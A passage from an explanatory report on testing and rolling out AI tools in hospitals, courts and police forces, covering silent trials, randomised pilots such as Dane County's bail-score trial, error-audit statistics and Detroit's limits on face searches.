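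The right pace differs from tool to tool. A law firm can adopt a research tool quickly if its lawyers open every cited case, because they will catch most errors before a judge sees them. A hospital has less reason to hurry with a scribe, since the benefit to patients is modest and a wrong drug in a note may go unnoticed for years. Police should be slowest with face searches that can lead to arrest, because an apology can't undo the harm. Angela Lipps received an apology, but she had lost five months, her home and her dog. A screening programme with patients and software similar to MASAI's can move faster, because the trial is evidence that serious harm is less likely.

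### Setting the bar

Before the first results arrive, the institution should write down how good the tool has to be. Requiring zero errors would rule out tools that make fewer errors than its own staff. In the 2025 test of legal research, the specialist tools were wrong about a fifth of the time, and the lawyers more often.

A fair comparison is between how people do the work now and how they would do it with the tool, including the checking. MASAI compared AI with two radiologists because that is what Swedish women would otherwise have had. The AI would have outperformed one radiologist more easily, but that result would have been less useful to Sweden.

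A tool that only matches the average person's error rate may not be good enough, because a faulty software update can put the same mistake into every clinic on the same day, whereas a careless doctor affects only their own patients. An institution that would be replacing many people's different errors with the same shared ones should ask for a lower error rate, or keep some of the work separate from the tool.

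An institution also has to decide how much worse a result it would accept in return for other benefits. The MASAI trial's 20% margin allowed for up to 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, based on the rate in the comparison group. Someone had to judge that acceptable before the trial began. The judgment is defensible because radiologists' time is scarce and can be used to save lives elsewhere, but a hospital that copies the margin should know that it is accepting this possible increase in cancers.

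Next comes the balance between false positives and false negatives. Suppose that acting on a correct alert does an amount of good b, and acting on a false one costs c. Acting is worthwhile when the chance that the alert is right exceeds:

c ÷ (b + c)

If catching a case of sepsis does ten times as much good as a false alarm does harm, staff should respond to any alert with more than a one-in-eleven (9%) chance of being right. For an arrest, the ratio is reversed under the old legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, so the chance would have to be above 91%. These limits apply to the weakest alerts the threshold lets through, because a good average can hide many nearly worthless alerts.

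The same face match can therefore be good enough for one purpose and not for another. A detective may reasonably spend an hour looking into a match with a 30% chance of being right, but should not arrest anyone based on it. The police need a separate threshold for each action that may follow a match.

Each group that the tool affects also needs its own limit, because an overall limit can hide bad results for a minority. Suppose a force accepts a false positive rate of up to 1%. If the rate is 5% for a group that makes up a tenth of the people searched and 0.5% for everyone else, the average is 0.95% and the tool passes. In the British test of face search software, the overall false positive rate at one threshold was modest, but the rate for Black women was about one in ten.

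An imperfect tool usually can't treat groups equally on every measure, so the institution has to choose which one to limit. Suppose a tool finds 80% of true cases in two groups and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If true cases make up 20% of one group and 5% of the other, 80% of alerts will be right in the first group but only 46% in the second. For police stops, the false positive rate is a sensible choice because it measures an innocent person's risk of being flagged. For cancer screening, sensitivity matters at least as much, and Gommers and colleagues checked that the improvement held across ages and levels of breast density.

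Checking a limit for each group requires enough cases from each group. By the rule of thumb for zero events, a police force needs about 3,000 searches without a false positive to show that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, and it needs that many for every group. A small force will not get that many searches from its own pilot, so it should ask for test results on the same software and threshold before it begins.

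## Silent trials and controlled pilots

Once an institution has decided how good a tool has to be, it can start testing without exposing anyone to the tool's mistakes. In a silent trial, it runs the tool on live cases but hides the output from decision-makers. If the results are good enough, it moves on to a pilot, where the output can affect decisions in a limited set of cases.

*Man and machine*, the review of AI and judicial decisions, separates how well a tool predicts from whether it improves its users' decisions. A silent trial can measure a tool's accuracy and compare it with the staff's. It can't show whether staff decide better with the tool, because they never see its output, but a controlled pilot can.

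### How a silent trial works

During a silent trial, the tool receives the same data as in real use, at the same moment and through the same computer systems. It stores each result, with the time and software version, where the decision-makers can't see it. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends that the output also stay out of the medical record and that researchers try difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before going further. Later, a separate team compares the stored results with what turned out to be true.

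Testing a tool on old records is cheaper than running a silent trial, but somebody has usually tidied the records. They may include a blood test that came back hours after the doctor had to decide, or leave out scans that were too blurred to keep. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes an eye-screening tool that matched specialists on stored images but failed in clinics in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out. A silent trial using the clinics' own cameras and connections would have exposed these problems before nurses depended on the tool.

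Hiding the output also keeps the tool from influencing the outcomes used to judge it. A doctor who saw a warning might prevent the predicted event, which would make a correct warning look wrong. A surgeon might operate because of a high score, and the operation would then look like proof that the score was right. Even in a silent trial, some correct warnings will look wrong, because doctors still act on their own suspicions and prevent some of the predicted events.

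During a silent trial, patients may miss warnings that could have helped them, and it is unclear what they should consent to. *Transforming sepsis management* discusses these ethical problems for sepsis tools. The usual defence is that nobody yet knows whether the warnings are any good. That defence weakens as good results accumulate, so the trial needs an end date. It also needs a rule for when the evaluators must alert staff, for example if the tool finds a dangerous drug dose they have missed.

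### A kidney model that failed on live scans

Some babies have a swollen kidney because urine doesn't drain properly. Many recover without treatment and others need surgery, so doctors repeat ultrasounds every three to six months, often for years. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children that was meant to predict from the ultrasound images which kidneys would need surgery. Its developers had 1,643 kidney examinations from 294 patients and held back a random fifth for testing. Given one test kidney that needed surgery and one that did not, the model scored the first higher 90% of the time.

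Between August and December 2020, a research team recorded the model's predictions for new patients without showing them to the doctors, who treated the patients as usual. On 523 new examinations, the model's score fell from 90% to 50%, no better than guessing. At the threshold the researchers had set, the model predicted surgery for every kidney.

The researchers looked for differences between the old and new data. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61, and more of the kidneys that needed surgery were on the right. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. Most of the problem was the image format, which had changed from JPEG to PNG. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, its score rose to about 85%. They then retrained it on both sets of data and ran another silent trial on 711 examinations,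 where it scored just over 90%.

More testing on the old images would not have revealed the fault, because those images had all been prepared the same way. Doctors would soon have noticed a model that recommended surgery for everyone, but they could easily have missed a format change that made the predictions somewhat worse.

Even the repaired model was of limited use. In the second silent trial, it found 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery but cleared only 54% of the others. Only 75 of the 711 examinations showed a kidney that needed surgery, so only about one alert in five was right. That accuracy may be good enough for deciding which children to monitor more closely, but not for deciding whom to operate on.

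The standard used to check the model's predictions was also imperfect. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, and they acknowledge that the decision to operate depends on the surgeon's judgement, the family's wishes and changing guidelines. If Toronto's surgeons sometimes operate unnecessarily, a prediction of obstruction in those cases still counts as correct. A hospital with a different approach to surgery would need its own trial.

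### From silent trial to pilot

Hospitals have no agreed way of running silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes an international review that found large differences in how researchers conduct them and what they measure. CANAIRI, an international group, is preparing guidance. Its founding paper, *Artificial Intelligence, in context* by McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), argues that a silent trial can test much more than accuracy, including data security, the choice of threshold, fairness between local groups of patients and how the tool fits into the working day. Kwong and colleagues went beyond accuracy by timing the software (under a minute per prediction) and surveying 44 families, of whom 68% supported using AI in their care.

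Melissa McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, wants silent trials to become mandatory for medical AI, according to mivision, an Australian eye-care magazine. The case is strong for tools that score or detect, because they run the same way whether or not anyone is watching, but weaker for chatbots, whose answers depend on what people type. In the British test of medical chatbots, the software did far better when given the full scenario than when members of the public used it, and a silent trial would have produced something like the better result.

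*Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation and deployment* (2025), by Jacqueline You and colleagues, places these tests in a longer sequence of four phases borrowed from drug development: safety, efficacy, effectiveness compared with an existing standard, and monitoring. In drug research, efficacy means a treatment works under favourable conditions, and effectiveness means it works in ordinary practice. A silent trial can provide much of the early evidence, and a controlled pilot can provide the comparison with existing practice. Park, Jackson and colleagues proposed a similar sequence in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (2020).

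The comparison with drugs has limits. Unlike a pill, software can change after approval, so a hospital may have to repeat an early phase when the vendor updates it. Few tools are ever tested for whether patients do better. One review is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a tool that first ran in Britain's National Health Service without clinicians seeing its output. The evaluators used the results to choose the tool's settings and prepare the safety case, the document that explains why it is safe enough to use.

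### How many clean cases are enough

If a tool completes its silent trial without a serious error, statisticians' rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on its true rate of serious errors. The chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is that rate. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3 ÷ n, except in small samples. So 300 cases without a serious error rule out only rates above about 1%.

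The limit rises quickly once errors appear:

| Errors found in 300 cases | Observed rate | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

All 300 cases must be ones where the tool could make the error being measured. To show that a tool misses no more than 1% of sepsis cases, a hospital needs 300 patients with sepsis. If 2% of its patients have sepsis, it has to run the tool on about 15,000 patients. A limit on false positives is easier to check, because most patients don't have sepsis.

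Each affected group also needs its own 300 cases. If a group makes up a tenth of the cases, the trial needs about 3,000, unless the evaluators deliberately include more people from that group. In the kidney study, the final model's sensitivity for girls was 100%, but only six of the examinations that showed a kidney needing surgery were of girls. With a sample that small, the model could be missing almost 40% of such cases in girls.

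Repeated tests of the same person add less information than tests of different people. The 711 examinations in the second kidney trial came from 202 children, and an image feature that leads to a wrong result once will probably do so again at the same child's next visit. A case counts as error-free only if somebody checked it, because cases that drew no complaint can still contain errors.

### Silent trials for courts and police forces

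Courts and police forces often can't check a tool's output against a known answer, as a hospital usually can once it learns what was wrong with a patient. Some of their tools are still easy to test. For example, a court could run a citation checker on every new filing for three months without showing judges the results. A law librarian would then look up every citation it flagged and a random sample of those it passed. If the checker finds an invented case in a live dispute, the evaluators should report it so that the judge doesn't rely on it, and record that they did.

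To test a tool that summarises evidence, two lawyers who haven't seen the summary could each list the points it should contain. Their disagreements show how precisely anyone can score the tool. The judge's ruling is a poor standard for scoring because the judge may have overlooked the same point as the tool, and appeals correct only some mistakes.

Risk scores for bail estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released. They are harder to test because a court can compare them with what released defendants do, but not with what the people it kept in jail would have done. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues call this the selective labels problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025). If judges already jail most people with high scores, the few they release are probably unusual, and results for them may not apply to the rest.

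Some of the outcomes a tool predicts also take years to observe. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier, correlated outcome during the silent trial. For a bail score, the court could record whether the defendant appears at the next hearing, which it will know within weeks.

A police force could run new face search software on its current cases without showing investigators the results. When investigators later identify someone from evidence unrelated to the face, such as fingerprints or bank records, evaluators check whether the software had found the right person. Because the investigators never saw the software's match, it can't have influenced them, as it could in a case where a face search led to the arrest.

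Many of the cases will remain unsolved. Suppose the force runs 200 searches, investigators identify the culprit independently in 80 of them, and the software was right in 60 of those. Its accuracy is 75% where the answer is known, but could be anywhere from 30% to 90% across all 200 searches. The force should publish this range as well as the 75%, because solved cases probably have better photographs.

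Silent trials don't suit live facial recognition. If officers don't stop the person who triggers an alert, the force can't confirm who it was. People who object to scanning crowds would also object to a trial that does it in secret. The force can better measure how many people the cameras miss by putting volunteers on a test watchlist.

Software that drafts police reports is the easiest to test. The officer writes a report as usual, the software drafts another from the recording of the incident, and somebody compares both reports with the video. The force also learns how many mistakes its officers make without the software.

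### Ways to run a pilot

Crime, illness and workloads change for reasons unrelated to a new tool, so a pilot needs a comparison group. The fairest way to create one is to choose at random where the tool is used.

| What chance assigns | Example | Advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | A judge sees a risk score in half of the hearings | Needs the fewest cases | What the judge learns from the score may affect the other hearings |
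| Professionals | Half of the doctors get an ambient scribe | Each doctor works in one consistent way | Doctors differ, so the pilot needs many of them |
| Sites | Half of the wards get a sepsis warning | Includes effects on whole teams | There are usually few sites |

Randomising by case suits a score or an alert, which staff can easily see in one case and not the next. The Swedish mammography trial used this design. Randomising by case works less well for an AI scribe, because a doctor who has learned to describe findings aloud for the software may also do so in visits without it.

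Randomising doctors avoids that problem but requires more data. A careless doctor's notes will tend to have more errors than a careful doctor's, so 100 notes by one doctor provide less information than one note from each of 100 doctors. The increase in the sample needed is roughly:

1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of notes per doctor and r is the correlation between notes by the same doctor. With 30 doctors, 100 notes each and a correlation of 0.05, the result is about 6, so the 3,000 notes give about as much information as 500 independent ones.

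Sites are the natural choice when a tool affects everybody in a place, as street cameras do. If every site is going to get the tool eventually, the institution can use a stepped-wedge design, in which sites start at random dates. Three courthouses might follow this timetable:

| Courthouse | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Without | With | With | With |
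| B | Without | Without | With | With |
| C | Without | Without | Without | With |

In spring, evaluators can compare courthouse A with its own winter results and with B and C in the same months. If delays fall everywhere in spring, they will also fall at B and C, so evaluators won't attribute the drop to the tool. The design also fits a staged rollout, because the institution can look at A's results before B begins.

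Three sites are too few, however, because they can start in only six orders. The results would fit the actual order best by chance one time in six. With four sites starting on different dates, the chance falls to one in 24. If the timetable is long, the software may also be updated partway through, so that the last site tests a different product from the first.

### Pretrial risk scores in Dane County

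Dane County, Wisconsin, ran one of the best pilots of a decision tool in any court. Soon after an arrest, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, a promise to return to court that costs nothing. The county wanted to know whether a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment would help commissioners make this decision.

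The score comes from a fixed formula, simpler than most of today's AI, that uses nine factors based on age and criminal history. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags people at higher risk of committing a violent crime. Another set of rules turns these ratings into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail, but the commissioner may ignore the recommendation.

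*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, in which a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. The commissioner received a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the person's age and criminal history only for even-numbered cases. In every case the commissioner also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or record.

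The Public Safety Assessment score could decide a close case. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing where the prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail for a man accused of assaulting his fiancée. The official called it "a close call" and chose a signature bond instead, to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

The first results cover 1,891 people. The percentages below come from the counts that Imai and colleagues published.

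| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| People | 943 | 948 |
| Given a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Given a signature bond and later rearrested | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Given a signature bond and not rearrested | 52.4% | 53.1% |

This comparison avoids the selective labels problem. Because printouts were assigned by case number, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would be rearrested if released without bail. If the printout improved decisions, fewer signature bonds would go to people who were later rearrested, and more would go to people who weren't. Both changes occurred, but each was only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

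In a more detailed analysis of the same data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the printout did not significantly improve the accuracy of bail decisions. The commissioners' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when they hadn't seen it and 24% when they had. In most of these cases, the recommendation was harsher than the commissioner's decision. If the county had followed the score automatically, it would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it.

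An earlier version of the paper, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), also tested Llama 3, a language model that is now old, and found that it recommended cash bail too often. For violent crime, the commissioners' own decisions were better than the risk score's, even if an unnecessary cash bail counted as only about a third as bad as releasing someone who went on to commit a violent crime.

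The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covers the whole trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 with a two-year follow-up. It found that commissioners followed the score to some extent. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% without it.

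But these changes made no measurable difference to outcomes. New crimes followed in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either. A trial of this size could still have missed a real difference of two or three percentage points. A pilot that measured only the commissioners' decisions would have looked like a success, because the score was influencing those decisions as intended.

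Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. People with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores, so commissioners learned little from the score. The county could have discovered this in a silent trial. Bail also seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested, so even an excellent score would have had little effect on crime or attendance.

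On 3 January 2020, without waiting for the trial's results, the county began providing the score in all eligible cases where the defendant was in custody, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) had announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The final report came four years later and found no harm from the score, so the early expansion probably did little damage, but the county could not have known that in 2020. A court that runs a similar pilot should keep randomising until it has the results, or return to its old procedure in the meantime.

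### The Croydon camera pilot

The Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition cameras on lampposts in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. Until then it had mounted them on vans. The force's own account, *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, reports 24 operations, 173 arrests and one false alert among more than 470,000 people. The force also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, and offences against women and girls by 21%.

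The false alert figure is good evidence, because the Met counted both the alerts and the people who passed. The crime figures are much weaker evidence. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) points out that the Met gave no evidence directly linking the fall in offences against women and girls to the cameras. The Met's announcement has no figures for similar streets without the cameras, so the fall might have happened anyway.

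The choice of Croydon adds to the doubt. The Met picked it because it was a crime hotspot and because earlier camera operations there had gone well. Places chosen after an unusually bad year tend to improve the next year even if nobody does anything. If the van cameras were already in use during the earlier period, the comparison is also partly between two ways of mounting the same technology.

An arrest every 35 minutes implies that the cameras ran for about 100 hours, or roughly 2% of the six months. The arrests could still have reduced crime by taking prolific offenders off the streets. But the operations also brought extra officers, who might have reduced crime without the cameras. In the British Transport Police pilot, officers at the deployments arrested 17 people without help from the cameras.

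The reported effect was also smaller by the end. HSToday's *12% Crime Reduction Following New Live Facial Recognition Pilot in UK* gives a 12% fall after three months, but the fall over the full six months was 10.5%. If crime was spread evenly over the period, that implies a fall of about 9% in the second half. The difference may be ordinary variation, but it is a reason not to announce results halfway through.

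The force could have got a better answer with little extra effort. On randomly chosen days, it could have sent the same number of officers but left the cameras off, then compared arrests per officer-hour with and without the cameras. To measure the effect on crime, it could have listed a dozen hotspots and used the cameras at half of them, chosen at random.

The Met still has a chance to do this. In June 2026 it announced that it would put static cameras in the West End and Soho by December and in other high-crime areas from 2027. In *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, cited Croydon's fall in crime as a reason for the expansion. If the force drew lots for the order in which the later areas get cameras, the expansion would become a stepped-wedge trial at almost no extra cost. The government could also require such comparisons.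 Inside Croydon's *Croydon MP promises new laws for Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that policing minister Sarah Jones has promised legislation on police use of the technology.

### What pilots miss

Even a well-designed pilot is usually too small to detect rare harms, and proving that a tool prevents them can be just as hard. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* discusses software that helps surgeons recognise the anatomy around the gallbladder. The software is meant to prevent bile duct injuries, but major injuries are so rare that proving a benefit will probably take many hospitals and years of follow-up. According to the review, better technical performance also doesn't prove that fewer patients are injured.

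Pilots also tend to attract unusually careful users. The physicians in the UC Davis scribe pilot were volunteers, and the judges in Quebec's pilot had an interest in AI or at least the patience to test it. If volunteers catch 80% of a tool's errors and their colleagues catch 50%, the share of errors that take effect rises from 20% in the pilot to 50% among the colleagues, even though the software is the same. A hospital can avoid this by drawing the pilot's users at random from all its doctors. If it can't make reluctant doctors take part, it should treat the results as a best case and measure the catch rate again when the next group starts.

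The software may also change during or after the pilot. *Beyond Time Saved*, a review of how hospitals evaluate scribes, lists repeated product changes during use as a normal feature of these tools. A change in the data can be as damaging, as the kidney model's failure with PNG files showed. The institution should therefore keep the cases from its silent trial, along with the true answers, and run every new version on them before staff use it. It should not share these cases with the vendor, who could otherwise adjust the software to pass the test.

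## Widening the rollout, monitoring it and stopping it

Even a good pilot covers only some of the people and places that will eventually use the tool. American health systems have become good at running pilots, but most haven't worked out how to move from a pilot to safe everyday use, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI pilot era is over for health systems*. Before each expansion, the institution has to decide what results it needs and who can block it.

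### How large each step should be

The rule of three also helps set the size of the next step. If a tool has made no serious errors so far, a step with m times as many cases as it has already handled could produce up to about 3 × m of them. After 300 cases without a serious error, a step of 900 cases could produce up to about nine, and a step of 30,000 could produce up to about 300.

Tripling the number of users each time would take a hospital from 30 doctors to about 800 in three steps. Each step should also add conditions that the pilot lacked, because a thousand more notes from quiet clinics reveal little about noisy ones. A hospital introducing an ambient scribe might use a plan like this:

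| Step | Who uses the scribe | Results needed before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 30 volunteers | Serious errors in at most 2% of drafts, and doctors catch at least 80% of planted errors |
| Second | 90 doctors, with the 60 new ones drawn at random | The 60 new users meet the same limits on their own |
| Third | 270 doctors, including noisy clinics and visits with interpreters | Every type of clinic meets the limits, and staff have practised working without the scribe |
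| Fourth | All 800 doctors | Weekly audits continue |

The hospital judges the new users separately because the volunteers' good results would otherwise raise the average. It should also decide beforehand what to do if a step misses its limits, such as fixing the problem and repeating the step, or going back to the previous one.

### Who may refuse the next step

Whoever chose the tool or promised savings from it has a reason to interpret the results favorably, so somebody else should be able to refuse a wider rollout. In Detroit, the police department can't change its face recognition policy without the approval of the Board of Police Commissioners, a civilian body.

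The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) describes how CommonSpirit Health, a large hospital group, was renegotiating its contract for an ambient scribe when the vendor could not meet its requirements on the use of patient data. Daniel Barchi, the group's chief information officer, said it told the vendor, "You're out". Data terms are easier to enforce than error rates because a vendor either accepts them or doesn't. To make its error limits as hard to dispute, a hospital has to write them down early.

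Another reason to refuse a tool is that nobody has said what it is for. Muhammad Siddiqui, chief information officer of Reid Health in Indiana, says in *AI regrets?* (Becker's Hospital Review) that his organisation used to pursue interesting ideas before fully defining the problem, but that it now starts with the need and the result it wants.

A regulator's approval can't replace a local decision. Of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025, only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, warns buyers that authorisation isn't enough to show that a device is safe or fair in a particular setting.

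### Why performance changes after launch

A tool can get worse even if nobody changes it. The causes listed in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* are changes in patients, clinical practice, equipment, coding systems and how common a disease is. A hospital that redesigns its admission form may move information to a field that the tool doesn't read. If a police force extends face searches from bank robberies to shoplifting, the pictures will come from different and often poorer cameras.

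Some variation in a tool's performance is also normal. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a tool for diagnosing COVID-19 over 19 weeks of use. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, the tool averaged about 70%, but its score ranged from 66% to 74% across the four quarters of that period. A hospital that checked it only in the best quarter would have overestimated its usual performance.

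Vendors change the software too. Digital Health Insights reports that nearly every product a health system buys will soon include an AI model that updates on the vendor's schedule, and that no health system can monitor all of them. Monitoring also costs money. UCLA Health in Los Angeles had fewer than 300 IT staff before it adopted Epic's records system in 2013 and now has more than 1,000. AI accounts for only part of that growth, but each new tool adds maintenance, training and monitoring work. An institution that can't monitor every tool should start with those whose errors do the most harm and are least likely to be noticed without monitoring.

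The way people use a tool can change as well. If doctors come to trust an AI scribe and catch fewer of its errors, more errors will remain in the signed notes. An audit of the drafts would miss this because the scribe is making no more errors than before, so the hospital has to audit signed notes too.

### Auditing 200 notes a week

Suppose a hospital checks 200 randomly chosen drafts a week from a scribe that makes a serious error in 2% of them. It expects four errors a week, but chance will move the count. The standard deviation, a measure of that movement, is:

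√(200 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 2

A common practice is to act when a count reaches three standard deviations above the expected count, which here means 10 errors. A scribe that hasn't changed would reach 10 by chance about once in two and a half years.

If the true error rate doubles to 4%, the hospital should expect to find eight errors a week, which is still below the limit of 10. The chance of finding 10 or more in a given week is about 28%, so detecting the increase takes 3.6 weeks on average (1 ÷ 0.28). There is a 7% chance that the count will stay below the limit for eight weeks. A hospital that produces 2,000 drafts a week would have about 140 extra drafts with serious errors during the average delay.

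The auditors can do better by keeping a running total, which statisticians call a CUSUM chart. Each week, they subtract 6 from the number of errors and add the result to the total, which never goes below zero. They act when the total reaches 5. They would therefore act after two consecutive weeks with nine and eight errors, although neither week reaches 10.

| Method | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 4% | Average time to detect a rise to 3% |
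|---|---|---|---|
| 200 drafts a week, act at 10 errors | 2½ years | 3.6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 200 drafts a week, running total | 3½ years | 3.1 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 400 drafts a week, act at 17 errors | 5½ years | 2.3 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 800 drafts a week, act at 28 errors | 5 years | 1.3 weeks | 4 weeks |

The running total is worth using because it needs no extra checking, but it doesn't speed up detection much when the error rate doubles suddenly. Larger samples speed it up more but take more staff time. At five minutes a draft, checking 200 drafts a week takes about 17 hours, and checking 800 takes about 67. A hospital could check 800 drafts in the week after each software update, when a sudden change is most likely, and 200 in other weeks.

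An average can also hide a local fault. If the share of drafts with a serious error rises to 20% in one of ten equally busy clinics and stays at 2% in the others, the overall rate is only 3.8%, and the hospital would take nearly a month to notice the problem. Auditors should record the clinic, the software version and the type of each error, and look for clusters even when the total is below the limit.

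### Comparing a radiology tool with five others

Auditing requires somebody to establish the right answer, which is slow and expensive for scans. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Stanford University that estimates how reliable each result is without waiting for that answer. The researchers trained five models of different designs to do the same job as a commercial tool that finds bleeding in the brain. The five models examine each scan separately, and the more of them that agree with the tool, the more confidence the radiologist should have in its result.

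A hospital can use this method without seeing inside the tool, which vendors rarely allow. The researchers tested it on nearly 3,000 scans. When the tool had reported a bleed, warnings about low agreement improved accuracy enough to outweigh the false alarms, however common bleeds were. When the tool had found no bleed, the warnings helped only if bleeds were fairly common.

The base rate explains the difference. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a bleed and the tool misses one. If the monitoring system flags 5% of the roughly 990 negative results, radiologists will re-examine about 50 scans to find, at best, one missed bleed.

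Models can agree and still be wrong. The monitoring models mostly failed on scans that radiologists also find hard, such as those with very faint bleeds, and their performance varied by sex, age and racial group. Each new use also requires training on its own set of scans with known answers. Fang and colleagues say the method can identify declining performance, but the results they describe concern confidence in individual scans. A hospital could record the share of scans with low agreement each week and treat a rise as a reason to audit, but a steady share wouldn't prove that the tool is still accurate.

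### How many hospitals check

In 2024, 58.1% of American hospitals monitored their AI tools after introducing them, according to a national sample cited in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. Most of those hospitals had no way to continuously detect changes in performance.

There is less evidence on clinicians' part in monitoring. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians. Yesil does not name the review, which makes the finding hard to check. The finding also covers only what researchers reported, and a hospital may have held monthly safety meetings that the paper didn't mention. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*,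 a separate review of how projects involve clinical staff, found that papers often report this involvement selectively. Even if the 12 were a random sample, up to about one in five clinical AI deployments overall could have such a mechanism.

So Yesil's headline, that deployment "ends" oversight by clinicians, goes too far, but little research on monitoring has been published. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found only 18 relevant studies, only some of which followed tools in live use. They concluded that monitoring is more useful when someone has already decided how to respond to a bad result.

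### Device updates agreed in advance

The maker of an AI medical device in the United States may need new FDA authorisation for a significant change, which can discourage improvements such as retraining a model on images from a new scanner. Since December 2022, federal law has let makers submit a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test and introduce them, and what risks they could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. Other significant changes still need the usual review.

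For example, the maker of a tool that detects brain bleeds could plan to retrain it every year and release the new version only if its sensitivity on a fixed set of scans has not fallen. This is a sensible compromise, but the maker's test scans may not resemble a particular hospital's. A hospital should ask for a description of the authorised changes, require notice of each one, and test the new version on its own saved cases before using it. Most ambient scribes don't count as medical devices, and American courts and police forces have no equivalent regulator, so notice of changes to those tools depends on the contract.

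### Detroit's limits on face searches

Detroit police bought face search software for $1 million in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. The policy they adopted in 2019 limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions. The policy, as quoted by the ACLU of Maryland, also stated that a result was only an investigative lead, not a positive identification. Police nevertheless arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023 after a wrong match.

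The department began to tighten the rules that August, when it revised its directive, Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2023), to require more investigation and supervision. In June 2024 the city settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested for shoplifting. It agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its practice, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) sets out the terms:

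- A second examiner and a supervisor must confirm every lead.
- Officers may not arrest anyone, or ask for a warrant, on the strength of a lead and a line-up alone. They need further independent evidence and written approval from two commanding officers.
- A supervisor must confirm that independent evidence points to the suspect before a photo line-up, which may not include a picture from the face search.
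- Prosecutors receive a report that includes the search photo and anything that makes it unreliable, such as poor light.
- The department reports its searches every week to the Board of Police Commissioners.

The department cannot weaken these protections for four years, and the court can enforce them. This gives the 2024 rules much more force than the 2019 warning, which relied on each detective to take it seriously.

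Searches then became rare. BridgeDetroit reports 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. The 2025 figure is 91% lower than the 2023 figure, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) shows one more by 12 April 2026. The department attributes the fall to policy changes from August 2024, but those changes can't explain all of the fall. Even if all 28 searches in 2024 took place before August, the pace was only 48 a year, less than half the 2023 figure. The earlier changes and the pending lawsuits probably contributed.

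Searches also produce leads less often. In 2020, 60% of 115 requests produced a possible match, compared with one of nine in 2025, according to the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025). The drop is too large to be chance. Examiners may be rejecting weak matches they would once have forwarded, or detectives may be saving face searches for the hardest cases.

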